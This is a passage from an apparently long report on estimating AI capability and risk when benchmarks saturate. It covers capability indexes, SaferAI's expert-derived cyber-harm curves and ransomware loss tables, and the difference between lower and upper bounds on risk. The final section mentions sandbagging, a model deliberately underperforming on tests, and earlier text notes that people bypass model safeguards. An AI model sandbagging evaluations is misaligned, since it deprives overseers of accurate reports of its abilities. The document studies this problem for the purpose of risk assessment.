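The explanation is that testers run frontier models on more benchmarks, and on newer ones that still separate strong models. Capability alone explained 12.6% of the variation in the standard errors. When Zhu added the number of scores per model, the share explained rose to 69%.

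Zhu points out that this result shows only the effect of coverage, so it doesn't show that saturation is harmless. In Zhu's statistical model, the error in logit(score) has the same spread at 99% as at 50%, so both scores count as equally informative about capability. A nearly perfect score is actually much less informative, and the model can't account for this difference.

A rough calculation shows how much the assumption matters. The standard errors of 0.187 and 0.084 imply about five times as much information about a typical model in the top fifth. If the random choice of questions is the only source of error, a score of 95% carries about a fifth as much information as a score of 50%. A frontier model with five times as many scores, all near 95%, would then have about the same standard error as an older model scoring around 50%. The real loss of information is probably smaller, because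 frontier models also take harder tests and score lower on them.

Zhu found more direct evidence of saturation in answers to individual questions, which were available for five benchmarks. Each of the five gave the most information about models below the 90th percentile of those tested on it, and less about the models at the top.

The top fifth of 782 models is also about 156 models, a much larger group than the frontier. Anthropic (2026) used its own version of Epoch AI's index in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on that report, most benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. A risk analyst can therefore have good capability estimates for strong models in general but a poor one for the newest.

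### What carries over to risk

The problem on the capability side applies to risk regressions too, because they use many of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's index includes at least five of the six excluded anchors, using developer-reported scores. Ho and colleagues fixed their original scale on one of these anchors, WinoGrande. Wang and colleagues' capability measure combines GPQA and MMLU, and Zhu's test flagged MMLU and the Diamond subset of GPQA.

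Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models. Epoch AI's evidence that benchmarks correlate well enough to justify a single index also consists entirely of rank correlations. Rank correlations measure agreement on order, so neither result shows that the distances between models on the index are right.

Rescaling benchmark scores can also change the distances between models without changing their order. When Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest attainable score becomes 100%. With a ceiling of 84%, scores of 60% and 75% become 71% and 89%, and the gap between the two models grows from 0.69 to 1.20 logits. The correction is sensible if the error rate is right, but a wrong rate distorts the spacing, most of all among the highest-scoring models.

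Nobody has shown that Zhu's effect would be as large for a risk slope, or that a risk slope would fall at all. If one did fall from 1.00 to 0.48, a model two standard deviations above the average would have 2.6 times the average model's odds of misbehaving, compared with 7.4 times before. Zhu had prices for about 500 models, but comparisons of misbehaviour cover far fewer, so ordinary sampling error could easily be larger than the effect of the anchors.

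The misbehaviour test used as the outcome in a risk regression may work differently across developers or model generations. Zhu's regression doesn't have this problem because a price means the same thing for every model. Changing the capability anchors can't reveal whether the misbehaviour test is at fault.

Zhu warns of circularity, because the exclusion list came from Zhu's own audit, with no outside evidence of contamination. The drop in the slope therefore shows how much the result depends on those six benchmarks, but not that they are contaminated.

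### Refitting the slope under several anchor sets

An analyst can find out how much a risk slope depends on the anchors by estimating it under several sets of them. It is best to choose the sets before looking at the misbehaviour data, because with ten anchors there are hundreds of possible combinations and some may happen to give a welcome answer. A reasonable selection would include:

- all the anchors
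- all but one, leaving out each in turn
- only anchors with independently produced scores
- only anchors that still separate recent models.

For each set of linking benchmarks, the analyst rebuilds the capability scale and refits the risk regression on the same AI models. Comparing the slopes requires a common unit, such as the distance between two reference models. Predicted risks for a few named models are easier to compare than slopes. The analyst reports the range of slopes and predictions across the sets, along with the usual confidence interval for each.

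Two slopes with overlapping intervals may still differ reliably, because they come from the same models. To account for this, Zhu resampled the price listings 4,000 times and recalculated the results for every anchor set each time. The spread of the differences between anchor sets shows how much of the change could be due to chance. A risk analyst could do the same by resampling AI models. The range across anchor sets can't replace this calculation, and it will be misleadingly narrow if all the sets share a fault.

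Järviniemi and colleagues ran part of such a check on misbehaviour data. They grouped models into capability quartiles by METR's time horizons, or by release date and similar models where METR had no figure, then repeated the analysis with Epoch AI's index. Quartiles use only the order of the models, so stretching the scale doesn't change the results unless a model moves to another group. But quartiles don't give a risk slope per unit of capability, which is needed to forecast the risk of a stronger model.

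Penney (2017) proposes another kind of check for school tests, a way of standardising scores that gives the same result under any rescaling that keeps their order. If a finding still holds when scores are standardised this way, the choice of scale probably didn't create it.

However, the order of scores alone often supports few conclusions. In later work, Bond and Lang report that, without further assumptions, their data fit both a test-score gap that shrinks after kindergarten and one that starts at zero and grows. They discuss tying the scale to adult outcomes instead, so that distances between scores mean something outside the test. For AI, an analyst could tie capability to the time that tasks take people, as METR does. Tying it to misbehaviour would defeat the purpose, because the analyst would be choosing the spacing between scores that makes the risk line fit.

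## Stating the risk of a model that has outgrown the benchmark

Even a carefully linked scale cannot measure capability beyond the limit of its hardest test. When a new model exceeds that limit, an analyst knows only that it is at least as capable as the test can measure, but a developer or regulator may still want a statement about its risk. Whether the analyst can justify a claim about risk depends on whether risk always rises with capability, and on whether the claim is that risk is high or low.

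### From benchmark tasks to yearly losses

SaferAI's method gets the relation between capability and risk from experts instead of a regression. Murray and colleagues first rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that span the whole range. For each one, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves every easier task, and mostly fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate a risk parameter, such as the probability that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware.

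Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. The analysts fit a probability distribution to each answer and interpolate between the tasks to get a curve.

Suppose the experts put the chance of breaking into a network at 20%, 22%, 30%, 55% and 70% for five tasks of increasing difficulty. A model whose ability lies halfway between the third and fourth tasks gets 42.5%. A model that solves all five gets 70%, and so does every stronger model.

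A Monte Carlo simulation combines the parameters. It draws a value for each one, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic across parameters. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

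Murray and colleagues choose only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, but later models can close that gap. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the tasks Anthropic ran it on. The experts' curve remains usable as scores rise, but more and more models end up at its last point.

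Replacing the benchmark means asking the experts again. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the expert study for a single attack scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Suitable replacements may also be scarce, since SaferAI examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept only two.

### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Besides Cybench, it uses BountyBench, which contains real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders for finding them. It compares yearly damage at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that "saturates" both benchmarks.

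In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The estimates at saturation were significantly higher still. Human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts.

The baseline for small-company ransomware assumes ten criminal groups, each attempting 200 attacks a year. About 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim roughly $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

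The language model also made estimates for this scenario. The table shows its most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Risk parameter | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
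| Number of criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

For every parameter, the change between the two columns is small compared with the ranges. Both small changes and small errors can compound when the risk model multiplies ten or more parameters. Human experts estimated far larger increases in total damage than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large, and the gap widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

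The other scenarios show no simple pattern. Amateur phishing had the largest increase from the AI of late 2025, because the language model's estimates assumed that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information on targets. For a scenario in which a state-level team cuts power to about a million customers, the estimates assumed no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits from the AI of late 2025, but meaningful help from AI that saturates the benchmark.

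Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. The models also leave out improvements in defence and haven't yet been checked against real incidents.

### The last point on the curve

In these models, "saturation" means the last point for which anyone gave an estimate, not a limit on how dangerous AI can become. The hardest Cybench task that the experts considered ranks 38th of 42, so the curve ends before the benchmark's hardest tasks. The risk model gives the same risk estimate for an AI that can barely solve every task on both benchmarks as for one that can do much more.

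Some parameters reach their last point before others. SaferAI tied five parameters of the ransomware scenario to Cybench and five to BountyBench. Cybench informs the steps after a break-in and the damage per attack, while BountyBench informs the break-in itself, the number of groups and the number of attempts. At the time of the study, the best result on BountyBench was only 12.5%. If Cybench saturates first, its five parameters stop responding to progress while the other five keep rising. Estimated damage will then grow more slowly, and the total won't show that half of the inputs have stopped changing.

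Placing a model on the curve also takes judgement, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks totalled no more than 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed the limit, so the agent counts as having reached task 14 even though it solved task 41. A model can therefore have some abilities from the upper end of the curve long before the risk model places it there.

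### A lower bound without an upper bound

Suppose risk never falls as capability rises. If r(C) is the risk at capability C, and a model's capability is at or above the ceiling c, then

r(C) ≥ r(c)

The risk at the ceiling is a lower bound on the risk of any model above it. It doesn't give an upper bound, because the curve could stay flat beyond c or climb towards 100%.

In the eleven-model example, the ceiling is at 7, where the true risk is 5.2%. An analyst can say that a model above the ceiling has a risk of "at least 5.2%". For the later model with a capability of 13, this is true but not very informative, since its risk is 25%.

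The 5.2% lower bound has to come from models whose capability the benchmark can measure. The regression that entered all capped models at 7 gives 7.1%, which is not a valid lower bound because it includes the higher risk of models well above the ceiling.

Real data are also noisy. If models scatter around the line by 0.8 log-odds units, a fit to the eight models from 0 to 7 estimates the line's height at the ceiling with a standard error of about 0.52 log-odds units.

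| Claim about models above the ceiling | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Typical risk, if the line is known exactly | 5.2% |
| Typical risk, with 95% confidence, from eight models | 2.3% |
| Risk of one particular model at the ceiling, with 95% confidence | 1.1% |

The last figure is the lowest because a particular model may be better behaved than is typical for its capability. A risk report about a single new model should use this figure, unless the model's own test results justify a tighter one.

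### When risk doesn't rise with capability

There is good reason to expect misuse risk to rise with capability, because an attacker with a stronger tool can usually do everything that a weaker tool allowed. There is less reason to expect this of a model's own misbehaviour, because its published relationships with capability are mostly weak and could be positive or negative.

Newer models may also have had better safety training. In the eleven-model example, training would have to cut the odds of misbehaviour by five-sixths to bring the model at 13 below the 5.2% bound. For a model at 8, a cut of about a quarter would be enough. The bound is therefore most likely to hold for models far above the ceiling, but the analyst can't identify those models from the benchmark. If only capped models received the new training, the uncapped ones provide no evidence about its effect either.

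SaferAI avoids part of this problem in its curves by assuming that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues justify this with reports that people can still bypass frontier models' safeguards. As safeguards improve, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that probability fell from 100% to 20% between two generations, the damage added by AI could drop even though the newer model was more capable.

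Defenders can use AI too, but SaferAI holds defences constant, partly because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. If companies used a new model to repair their software before criminals could exploit it, yearly losses might fall as capability rose. A lower bound on losses would then apply only if defences had not changed.

Some falls in estimated risk may come from the estimation method. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated damage was lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The language model reasoned that current tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. It also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average. For quantities without a natural maximum, such as costs, SaferAI calculates the average as

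mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With lowest, most likely and highest values of 5, 10 and 60, the mean is 17.5. If an estimator reduces only the highest value to 15, the mean drops to 10.

The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, which should be impossible because the imagined AI can do both. The human experts' combined estimates rose steadily with difficulty, but Murray and colleagues caution that the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged this pattern. The rise is therefore weak evidence that real risk increases steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do.

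### Four ways past the ceiling

To go beyond a lower bound, an analyst needs to know how the risk curve continues and where the model lies on it. The four main remedies provide different parts of this information.

| Remedy | Shape of the curve above the ceiling | The model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate the curve | assumed | unknown |
| Ask experts about harder, hypothetical tasks | judged by experts | unknown until someone builds the tasks |
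| Use a harder test | needs new data or new estimates | measured, up to the next ceiling |
| Measure the risk directly | not needed | not needed |

**Extrapolation** takes the least effort and has the weakest support. Even in the eleven-model example, where the line is straight, the forecast for a capability of 13 depends heavily on where the analyst places the capped models. Expert curves are often not straight. For the first break-in, SaferAI's experts described a flat stretch, a jump at the tasks that involve exploiting vulnerabilities, and another flat stretch. For the final step of encrypting the victim's data, they expected little change at first and then a steep rise. Extending the last segment of either curve could produce a badly wrong forecast.

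Risk might also level off for reasons unrelated to AI. Some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware criminal isn't technical, since the LockBit gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others thought AI would let newcomers work without a gang. The dispute is about criminal markets, so more benchmark results won't settle it.

**Harder hypothetical tasks** extend the curve using expert judgement. With ten parameters and five tasks per benchmark, each expert already gives 50 estimates per round, and two more tasks per benchmark would add 20. The estimates also become less reliable on harder tasks, where experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage, although their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so much of the growth in risk on the hardest tasks may have to come from the number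 of attackers and the damage, on which experts agree least.

A longer curve also doesn't show where an existing model falls on it. If the new tasks exist only as descriptions, no one can run a model on them, so a model at the top of the old benchmark could be anywhere on the added section.

A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* proposes skipping the benchmark and having experts estimate a model's yearly damage directly, using everything that testers know about it. The commenter doubts that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Direct estimation has no ceiling, but the experts have to start again for each new model, and it doesn't produce a curve that others can apply to future models and check later.

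**A harder test** makes the model's capability measurable again. The best tests have tasks that resemble the harm in question. SaferAI found that experts' risk estimates responded much more to BountyBench than to Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic.

AISI's network range goes further in this direction, requiring a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In spring 2026, AI models finished the whole attack in three of ten runs, and then in six of ten. With so few runs, these results are imprecise. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. Two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten runs each about a quarter of the time.

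The range is nevertheless close to its limit. Success in all ten runs would show only that a model's true success rate is above about 74%, and ten runs couldn't distinguish it from a much stronger model. But a perfect result would still be more direct evidence of potential harm than a perfect score on a science exam, because it would show that the model can attack a network of that kind from start to finish.

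The long chain of steps also delays the ceiling effect. If every step has the same independent chance of success, finishing three runs in ten corresponds to 96.3% per step, and six in ten to 98.4%. A benchmark that scored each step separately would look nearly saturated, while the full attack still separates the two results. However, weaker models score near the floor, since one that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish only about 3% of its runs. Testers can measure both weak and strong models by recording how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes.

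**Direct measurement** removes the need for a capability score. When the risk is a model's own misbehaviour, testers can run the model and count how often it misbehaves. For a rare behaviour, this takes many runs. If 100 runs produce no cases, the upper limit on the rate is 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no cases. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

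When the risk is that people will use AI to cause harm, researchers can run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues count such studies among the most comprehensive sources of evidence, along with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully. Both methods are expensive, and their results go out of date when the next model appears. They also can't test some harms, since nobody can recruit a state's top espionage unit for a realistic trial.

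Data on real attacks can be used to check the curve, but they arrive too late to inform a decision about releasing the AI model. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine data theft with encryption. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If it doesn't appear, the top of the curve is probably too high, although it is hard to prove what caused a change in attacks because attacks and AI capability change together.

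### Showing that risk is low

A ceiling weakens a claim that risk is low more than a claim that it is high. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 5% in the eleven-model example, and the analyst knows the risk line. The analyst can then conclude that any typical model above the ceiling exceeds the limit, without knowing how far above the ceiling it lies. If the limit is 10%, the analyst can't tell from the score whether a model exceeds it, because a model at 8 is below the limit and a model at 10 is above it.

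For scores below the ceiling, the analyst can set both a lower and an upper limit on typical risk. For models that score 5, the fit to the eight uncapped models gives a typical risk of 2.9%, with an upper 95% limit of about 5%, which supports a claim that their typical risk is below 10%. The analyst has no such upper limit for a capped model.

Murray and colleagues illustrate their method with a lower bound on risk. If a model scores above some level, they can be 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. A capped score can support that claim. The American aviation regulator requires an upper bound instead. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To make a comparable promise about an AI model, a developer would need an upper bound on its risk.

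That bound has to come from something other than the saturated benchmark. It may come from direct tests of the model's behaviour, from evidence that safeguards keep attackers from using its abilities, or from a step in the attack that AI can't improve. In the small-company ransomware scenario, even a 100% success rate would raise yearly damage only to about $1.6 billion if the number of groups, their attempts and the damage per attack stayed at the baseline. But experts found it hardest to agree on how much AI would change those quantities.

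Weak testing makes claims of low risk even harder to support. A model may score below its true ability because testers failed to elicit its full performance, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Even a score well below the ceiling is then only a lower limit on capability. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this error, if included in risk models, would outweigh every other parameter, because the error lowers all the estimates at once. As long as risk rises with capability, a finding of high risk still holds, since the true risk can only be higher, but a finding of low risk needs separate evidence that the tests captured the model's full ability.
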